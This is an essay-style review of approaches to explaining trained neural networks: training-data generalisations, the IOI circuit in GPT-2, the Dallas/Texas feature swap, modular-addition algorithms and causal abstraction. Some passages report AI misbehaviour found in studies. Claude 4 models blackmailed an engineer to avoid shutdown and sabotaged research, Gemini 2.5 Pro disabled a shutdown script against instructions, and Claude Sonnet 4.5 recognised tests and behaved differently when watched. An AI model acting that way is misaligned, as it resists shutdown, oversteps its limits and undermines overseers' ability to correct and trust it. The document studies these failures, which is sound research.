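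Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for understanding a trained network. A useful description would let engineers write a program that recognises images or plays Go without any training. The training recipe is already useful, because someone who knows it can change it to build a network for a different task. They add that the weights alone are of little use for anything except the original task. That claim holds up poorly today, since companies routinely adapt models that they received as a file of weights, although they mostly do so by training them further.

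### Why a trained network may have no short description

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put a reasonable game at 800 moves with 100 options each, which makes

100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰

possible games. A rule that eliminates half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. They also think that the rules of good play have a long tail, so that after any small number of them, the remaining rules would still improve a player's game considerably. A short description of a strong Go network would therefore leave out much of what makes it strong.

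People have written instructional books about Go for a very long time without finding a compact strategy, which is better evidence that none exists than the number of possible games. Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have as many possible games as you like, and its winning strategy still fits in a couple of sentences.

Lillicrap and Kording's deeper reason is that most of the information in a network comes from the world, and much of the world is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, so a network has to store them to use them. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had trouble getting below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand the smaller networks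 either.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that neural networks can be described in the way physics describes a gas, with temperature and pressure standing in for countless atoms. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that rough descriptions can be useful, for example in predicting eye movements. They also accept that someone may one day find a compact description of trained networks, or that brains may turn out to be easier to understand because they are more modular.

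They were writing for neuroscientists and wanted them to study how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) had already suggested that the brain optimises cost functions (objectives) that differ between regions and change as the brain develops. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Blake Richards, Lillicrap and others, 2019) turned this into a general framework for explaining neural circuits by their objectives, learning rules and architectures.

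It is hard to tell whether such an explanation is correct for brains. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. So we can't infer the brain's objective, if it has one, from a good fit. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because their engineers chose the objective.

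*Beyond the reducing valve* also lists a fourth ingredient, training data, which poses a problem for the argument. Lillicrap and Kording treat the data as incompressible. A published recipe is short because it gives only the location of the photographs, which take up far more space than the weights. On Franklin-Hall's causal economy account, a short label doesn't make an explanation more economical, so "trained on ImageNet" would be very uneconomical. To keep the explanation short, researchers have to find out which general properties of the data matter.

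### Describing the whole system

In a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly against taking networks apart. They regard a large model as a complex system, like the weather or a mind, in which huge numbers of parts interact. Meteorologists don't forecast storms by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress the workings of an enormous model into an account a person could understand. They recommend working from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns in behaviour and in the activity of many neurons at once.

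Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a trained network to have useful high-level descriptions, while Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any compact description would work for a difficult task. The weather analogy helps only if networks have something like air pressure, which we can measure without knowing about the molecules and use to predict what happens next. Researchers have to show case by case that such a quantity exists.

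Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that some good explanations of networks cite no causes. A topological explanation appeals to how a whole system is connected, such as the average number of steps between two nodes, or to the overall shape of the data. Rabiza takes the conditions for such an explanation from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The system must have a topological property, and the thing to be explained must be an empirical fact. It must also be true that the fact would have been different if the property had been different, and citing the property must answer the question someone asked.

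Rabiza's simplest example comes from a 2014 post by Chris Olah. A network has to sort points on a line into two classes. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with only one hidden unit per layer will fail, however many layers it has. Each unit's output either always rises or always falls as its input rises, so the points stay in order or come out in reverse, and A remains in the middle. The last step applies a single cut-off, which can't separate the middle from both ends. Two units in a layer are enough. If one switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, a point belongs to A when only one of them is on.

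This is about as good as a short explanation gets, because it covers every possible setting of the weights, so nobody has to examine them. Rabiza calls it non-causal because mathematics guarantees the failure. That label isn't obviously right, since adding a unit is an intervention that makes success possible, and Rabiza accepts that the topology and the causal structure coincide in this example.

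This kind of explanation also accounts for failure better than success. The network must fail with one hidden unit, but adding a second doesn't guarantee success, because training still has to find suitable weights. Rabiza extends the point to claim that data with n dimensions needs n + 1 hidden units. That is too general, because it depends on one class surrounding the other. If all of A lay to the left of B, one unit would be enough. A limit on the number of units also can't explain why a language model completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin", since a large model has enough units to name either the right capital or the wrong one.

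### Kinds of training data as causes

The most useful current generalisations about language models concern their training data. Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, is one such hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a language model learns from vast amounts of text in pretraining to write in the voices of many different characters. Later training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. We can then predict what the model will do in a new situation by asking what such a character would do. The hypothesis describes characters and training data without referring to neurons or circuits.

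*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Safety training, or training for other skills, might have accidentally encouraged this behaviour. Or safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, might not have prepared the model for these dilemmas, where it used tools on its own. In that case, the model might have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and done what AIs in such stories usually do.

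Kutasov and colleagues came to favour the gap as the explanation. When they gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often, as one would expect if the safety training had become attached to a character called Claude. They also generated 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, none of it aimed at blackmail or the other test scenarios, and trained a base model on it. That model misbehaved less than one trained without the stories.

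Their other evidence is that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. This counts against the idea that safety training had caused the problem. It is weaker evidence about training for other skills, because these runs used environments aimed at preventing harm.

The most informative experiments compared different sets of examples. The rates below are for Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

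| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with the reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the 30-million-token sets showed the AI behaving well, so good behaviour alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The advice examples are more striking because the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and the AI only has to discuss it thoughtfully.

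Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from the process that produced the advice examples. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. This comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the users' questions stayed the same while the answers changed. But rewriting an answer can alter its tone, clarity and length as well as its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

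The researchers' causal generalisation is roughly that a model behaves better in unfamiliar situations if its training includes explanations of why some choices are better, not just examples of it making them. They found further support by training models on documents about the constitution together with positive stories, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They don't know why documents worked better than the same information in chat form, and they say several of their findings lack a complete mechanistic explanation.

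### Why two leading teams gave up on complete decomposition

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still left substantial errors, with no sign that these would go away. Self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a removed component, made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to use tools and long chains of reasoning, which made the computation as a whole far more complicated.

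The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would generalise better to unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly didn't.

An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much researchers can explain without examining a model's internals. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal and had been told that the machine would shut down before it could finish them all. It sometimes disabled the script that controlled the shutdown, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The explanation is a causal generalisation about the prompt,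 and the researchers tested it by changing the prompt.

A different case did require access to the model's activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to weaken the model's awareness of being tested. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The result shows that an internal variable affects the model's behaviour, but doesn't explain how the model detects a test or what it does with that information. The variable was also hard to identify. Google DeepMind reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone.

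The DeepMind team still uses the methods that proved useful. It steers models, trains simple classifiers, called probes, on their activations, and uses sparse autoencoders to find things nobody thought to look for. It regards complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and judges it by whether it helps with practical tasks.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could never have justified their work by predicting its uses. Another, who linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The change of plan is good evidence that decomposing large models has been slow and expensive. It doesn't show that a complete decomposition is impossible or would explain nothing.

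A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also turned away from its long-term plan of decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention, finding the causes of actual incidents, and studying how models think and how training generalises. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This is a problem for explanations like the one DeepMind gave for Gemini, because if Gemini hadn't written down its confusion, the researchers might have needed much longer to guess what to change.

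Anthropic doesn't always divide its models into parts when it looks inside them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could read well and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

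### New conditions and single cases

A generalisation may hold only under the conditions in which someone tested it. For example, Anthropic found that safety training on chat was enough to make models behave well when people mostly used them for chat, but not once models began to act on their own with tools. Anthropic could not have identified this limit from the chat results alone.

Much the same happened when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its tests. The rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. The low rate was real, but it was little help in predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Lindsey writes more generally that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

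The other difficulty is that we may know how a network was trained and still not be able to predict what it will do on a given input. In the table, the extra training reduces misbehaviour from 22% of runs to 3%. Suppose it never causes misbehaviour in a run that would otherwise have gone well. Then it makes a difference in 19 runs out of 100. The trained model behaves well in 97 runs, but it would have behaved well in 78 of those without the extra training, so the training accounts for its good behaviour in about a fifth of them.

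The original model misbehaves in 22 runs, and the extra training would have prevented this in 19 of them, or 86%. Lack of the right training is therefore quite a good explanation of a typical failure, even though having that training is a poor explanation of a typical success. The rates don't identify which failures the training would have prevented or which successes depended on it.

Defenders of explanations based on training can reply that these claims are at least testable. Researchers can change the data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes, as Kutasov and colleagues did. They can also test the new model in situations unlike its training data. The advice examples did well by this standard, because the model trained on them also had the best overall score in a broader automated audit.

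Such experiments are becoming easier to run. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

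Results like these are good evidence that a method reduces a failure. But the agents were searching for higher scores, so a winning method may include parts that contribute nothing. Finding out which parts matter takes further trials that remove them one at a time. Anthropic also cautions that the audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

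Retraining is also a limited way to explain a single event, because the new model may differ from the original in many ways the researchers didn't intend. If a model has just disabled a shutdown script, it is usually quicker to keep the same model and change the prompt, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini. This can establish what the behaviour depends on, but two different algorithms inside the model could produce the same dependence.

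## What does naming an internal mechanism add?

Nobody can test an image classifier on every possible image, so a generalisation about its behaviour always rests on a small sample. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety in high-stakes uses therefore requires knowledge of a network's functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together. With this knowledge, someone can predict how the network is likely to respond to untested inputs.

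Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them online. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. A method that highlights the important regions of a picture would pick out the label but not explain why it outweighs the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to understand. The same weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be disastrous.

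Once somebody has noticed the problem, the airport probably only needs to know that a written label can override the object. Knowing about the neurons is more useful before then, because it gives a tester a reason to try labels.

Kästner and Crook contrast this approach with methods that explain one decision at a time. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to show which features of an input mattered most for a classification. They consider such methods useful but don't think any number of these explanations would add up to an account of the whole network.

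The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, have been offered as proof that a better account is possible. Chris Olah and others sorted the neurons in its early layers by what they respond to, then traced the connections leading to the ones that respond to curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its outline is simple. Detectors for small edges feed detectors for short lines, which feed detectors for longer lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors. One of the researchers then set the weights of a copy by hand, and it responded to test images much as the trained circuit did. Lillicrap and Kording wanted a description that would let engineers write the program without training. This one meets their standard for detecting curves, but not for recognizing whole objects such as dogs or balloons.

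### What counts as a mechanistic explanation?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. A chatbot also includes a rule for picking a token from the network's probabilities, and it may include search tools or several models working together. DeepMind used Gemini's written reasoning to explain why it disabled a shutdown script, so that explanation would count as system-level.

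An ontic explanation cites things that really exist. In one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's examples, a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. It is less clear what counts as really existing in a neural network, whose parts are numbers. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, assumes that neurons are abstractions of parts of the hardware, and admits that the issue deserves more discussion. It is even more doubtful that features from a sparse autoencoder really exist in the network being explained, since they come from a second network.

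A causal-mechanistic explanation has to follow the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" cites something real but gives no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations that cite only correlations, purposes or general laws. A generalisation about training data would fail this test even if researchers had confirmed it thoroughly.

An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it to be wrong. "This neuron has something to do with Texas" is hardly falsifiable until someone predicts what should happen when the neuron's activation changes.

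Behind the definition is the idea that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps it takes from input to output. The researcher's job is to recover those steps. One child might know that 7 × 8 is 56 from memorising the table, while another adds up eight sevens. An explanation that says "the child adds sevens" gets the right answer for both but describes only one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement about the final answer behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires

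sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

where sᵢ is the intermediate value that the explanation gives and xᵢ is the network's own activation. How close the match has to be depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to guarantee a system's safety needs a closer one than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

People also have to be able to understand the steps. A model may use concepts that humans lack, though we could presumably learn some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for those that nobody could ever translate into human terms. They conjecture that such concepts don't matter much, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans could understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde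 and Jaburi don't argue for either version, but they think researchers should consider changing direction if even the weak one turns out to be false.

Kästner and Crook are more confident because biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for things that were unfamiliar at first. That record is encouraging, but it includes only the things biologists managed to understand.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

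GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its circuit for naming the indirect object of a sentence is still a standard example, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task to study why the model sometimes gets it wrong.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the correct name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the other name's. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model assigned the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

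Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the model's output, and found 26 attention heads that account for most of the behavior they studied. They sorted these heads into seven groups.

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
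| Induction heads | Do the same job, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Carry this to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Take over if the name movers are missing |

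The researchers checked several of these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the word "John" and the position where "John" first appeared, and that the position matters more. Altering the position information coming from the duplicate token and induction heads shrank the gap between the two names by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. It would be hard to discover this from the model's answers. A researcher who wants to redirect the model now knows that changing the position works better than changing the name.

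Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads were enough by replacing each remaining head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The circuit kept 87% of the original gap. They call this faithfulness, but in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms it is only behavioural faithfulness. If a network had two identical circuits running in parallel, a researcher who had found only one could get a perfect score.

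Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. Let F be the average gap between the two names, M the whole model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads from the circuit. Then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the model M has two parallel circuits and C includes only one, removing that one stops C from doing the task while M performs as before, so the score is high. A complete circuit would have a low score for every K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one. The researchers first tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and the scores were small. They then built sets one head at a time, each time adding the head that raised the score most. The highest-scoring set reached 3.09, or 87% of the gap in the intact model. These sets mixed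 heads from several groups, and the researchers mostly couldn't interpret them.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But the simpler circuit did worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have picked the less complete circuit.

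Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. The circuit finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, so repeating both should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't explain the increase.

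Two causal generalisations fit the original sentences almost perfectly. One is that the model names the person who isn't the subject of the last clause, and the other is that it names whichever person appears only once. Only the second gives us reason to expect these errors. Knowing the mechanism helps us choose between the two, though Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found the difficult sentences without it.

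The mechanism doesn't fully account for the result either. The model still preferred the right name more than three times out of four, though one might expect it to do little better than guess if repetition were all that distinguished the two names. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that didn't occur in the sentences they had used to find the circuit.

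### Swapping Texas for California

Researchers had to work out one by one what the attention heads in the indirect object circuit do, and they also had to interpret the learned features that make up the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt. That graph describes a replacement model with 30 million features, not Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

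The researchers sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then suppressed one group at a time by pushing its activations below zero. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" stayed mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They could therefore change which state the answer was linked to separately from whether the answer was a capital.

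In the best-known test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, made a second graph and found the features that represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned only Dallas.

Someone who had only a generalisation about prompts could change the answer by changing the city. The graph also shows where to intervene between the city and the answer, which would be useful if they couldn't change the prompt or wanted to know what the model had inferred from it.

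Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the model's final output, where nothing guarantees a match.

The swap shows that the state features can control the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much they contributed to the original "Austin", because Lindsey and colleagues think the model has a shortcut that skips the state alongside the two-step route. A model that relied mainly on the shortcut might still answer "Sacramento" if someone activated the California features strongly enough. In some swaps where the replacement wasn't a US state, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly, and they suggest that those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

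Sometimes an intervention works only at a particular position in the text. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing those features there and activating one for "green" made the model more likely to end the line with "green", while the same change at other positions had no effect. So a researcher who knew the right features but changed them only near the rhyme would have wrongly concluded that they did nothing.

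The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the relevant features.

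### Two ways to add on a clock

For a small enough task, researchers can check every possible input, leaving no cases untested. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means going back to 0 after 58, much as a clock goes back to 1 after 12. The two networks they examined most closely got all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums right, but used different algorithms.

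Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The first, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds the angles of the two numbers, as we do when we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. This requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The second, the Pizza, finds the point halfway between the two numbers and gets the answer from that point's direction from the centre of the circle.

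A clock face shows why this works. The numbers 1 and 3 add to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 add to 16, which is 4 o'clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. Every pair that adds to 4 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to identify the line to find the sum. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 add to 8, and 2 and 8 add to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

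For inputs a and b, the score of a possible answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Either score is highest when c is correct. The extra factor in the Pizza formula approaches zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides.

The Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. On one circle, neighbouring numbers are 3/59 of a turn apart, so numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite each other and the factor is only 0.03. On another, the spacing is 17/59 of a turn, which brings the same pairs close together and gives a factor of 0.93.

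When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% and, as the formula predicts, it got every sum wrong when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4%, while the Clock network still got every sum right. Even with one circle, the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs. So knowing the algorithm helps predict how damage will affect a network that makes no mistakes when intact.

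Two other measurements distinguished the networks. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the scores respond to a small change in each input. The two inputs had almost identical effects in the Pizza network, because it only uses their average, but usually had different effects in the Clock network.

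The outputs alone could have revealed the difference, because the Pizza network's score for the correct answer varies with the distance between the inputs. But someone who checked only which answer scored highest would have missed it, and without the Pizza algorithm in mind, they would have had little reason to sort the scores by distance.

Zhong and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by varying how much it could adjust its attention. As they went from no adjustment to full adjustment, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels. Many other networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

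Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10.

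A prime such as 59 has no factors to divide by, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron has a frequency, which determines how far apart it places neighbouring numbers on its circle. It is active for a set of answers that are close together on that circle, and most active for those in the middle. One such set contains many candidates, but sets from several frequencies overlap most strongly at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. When they relabelled the numbers to give every neuron the same frequency, neurons from all three types of network looked alike.

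They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. If each neuron has a single frequency and the frequencies are random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm whenever the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus, and ρ and δ are both between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and nine for n = 5,900. A task with a hundred times as many numbers needs only four more. The counts in trained networks grew in the same slow, logarithmic way.

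We can count one algorithm here or two, depending on how much detail we include. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write in several ways. The shared description explains why such different networks can work with so few frequencies. It doesn't explain why a Pizza network with a single circle fails on numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle, while a Clock network doesn't. Explaining that still requires distinguishing the two.

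### Do networks come apart into parts?

Joachim Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, doubts that the field's central results are mechanistic explanations. Others have argued that systems with a sufficiently complex structure can't be explained mechanistically because they resist being divided into parts. Neural networks look like such systems, so either they are less complex than they look, or interpretability researchers are producing something other than mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that the evidence counts against the first option and that central case studies support the second.

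GPT-2 small provides some evidence for Stein's view. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any single feed-forward block except the first, but could no longer do it when they removed all the later blocks together. The later blocks matter as a group, but removing them one at a time doesn't show what any of them does, and the circuit doesn't give them a role. The sets of heads that exposed the circuit's incompleteness are also awkward for the explanation, because they cut across its seven groups. The Dallas graph has gaps too, since it takes the attention patterns as given. If a mechanistic explanation can't have gaps, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, neither case provides a complete one.

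A mechanist can reply that heads and blocks are the wrong parts, and that directions or groups of features might separate more cleanly. Rabiza notes that mechanists accept parts that scientists have only inferred, and that a mechanism can contain loops and non-linear interactions. Williams and colleagues treat how to decompose a network as an open question, which leaves room for this reply. But a mechanist who can always propose different parts will never have to admit that a network has none. The reply is convincing only once someone finds the new parts and they pass a test that the old ones failed.

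Kästner and Crook answer a related worry about size. They argue that nobody needs to examine GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and an abstract description is often enough. This is a good answer to the worry about size, but it doesn't address Stein's objection, which is about how the parts are organised. Even a small network could have parts that can't be separated.

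It seems more promising to say that a network can be decomposable for some tasks and not for others. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 could be broken into parts well enough for a person to rebuild them, and researchers can write the modular addition algorithms as formulas. A language model's computation might likewise divide neatly into parts when it names a capital and hardly at all when it judges an essay. Lindsey and colleagues' success with a quarter of their prompts would fit this view, but it would also fit if the model were decomposable throughout and their method often missed the parts.

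Finally, a mechanist could stop calling these explanations mechanistic and keep the results. Haiku would still answer "Sacramento" when someone replaces the Texas features with the California ones. That is a useful causal generalisation about a variable inside the model. But Kästner and Crook wanted to anticipate what a network will do in situations nobody has tried, and a list of successful interventions is less help with that. Wang and colleagues had an account of how GPT-2's heads work together, which let them predict that repeating both names would confuse the model.

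## How is a short description tested against the network?

If a network computes some value partway through, then changing that value should change the answer in a way we can predict. Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general definition of when a short description matches a network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the description as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. The network is the low-level model, L, with a variable for every activation. The description is the high-level model, H, and may have only a few variables.

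Comparing the two requires two translations. The first, τ, turns the values of the network's variables into values for the description's variables. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the description. Under these translations the description is correct if

τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where "Solve" stands for the values that all the variables take when the model runs. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the description. Both routes should lead to the same values.

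This equation doesn't guarantee that each variable in the description has its own place in the network, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, does. The researcher divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the description and one for leftovers, and gives a rule for reading each variable from its group. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a small network in which two neurons compare the inputs x₁ and x₂:

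a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are at zero if the inputs are equal; otherwise, exactly one is positive. The variable "x₁ and x₂ are the same" is therefore true when a = b and false otherwise, so the rule reduces many pairs of activations to two values.

### Moving a value from one run to another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and always gets the right answer. Someone proposes that it first computes w = x + y, stores w in a particular hidden value, h, and then adds z.

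To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3), where w should be 3 and the output is 6. We then run it on (4, 5, 6), where w should be 9, and store h. Finally we run (1, 2, 3) again but overwrite h with the stored value. If the description is right, the network now adds 9 and 3, and the output changes from 6 to 12.

This is activation patching, except that the researcher also makes the same swap in the description to get a prediction, then compares it with the network's output. Geiger and colleagues call the operation an interchange intervention.

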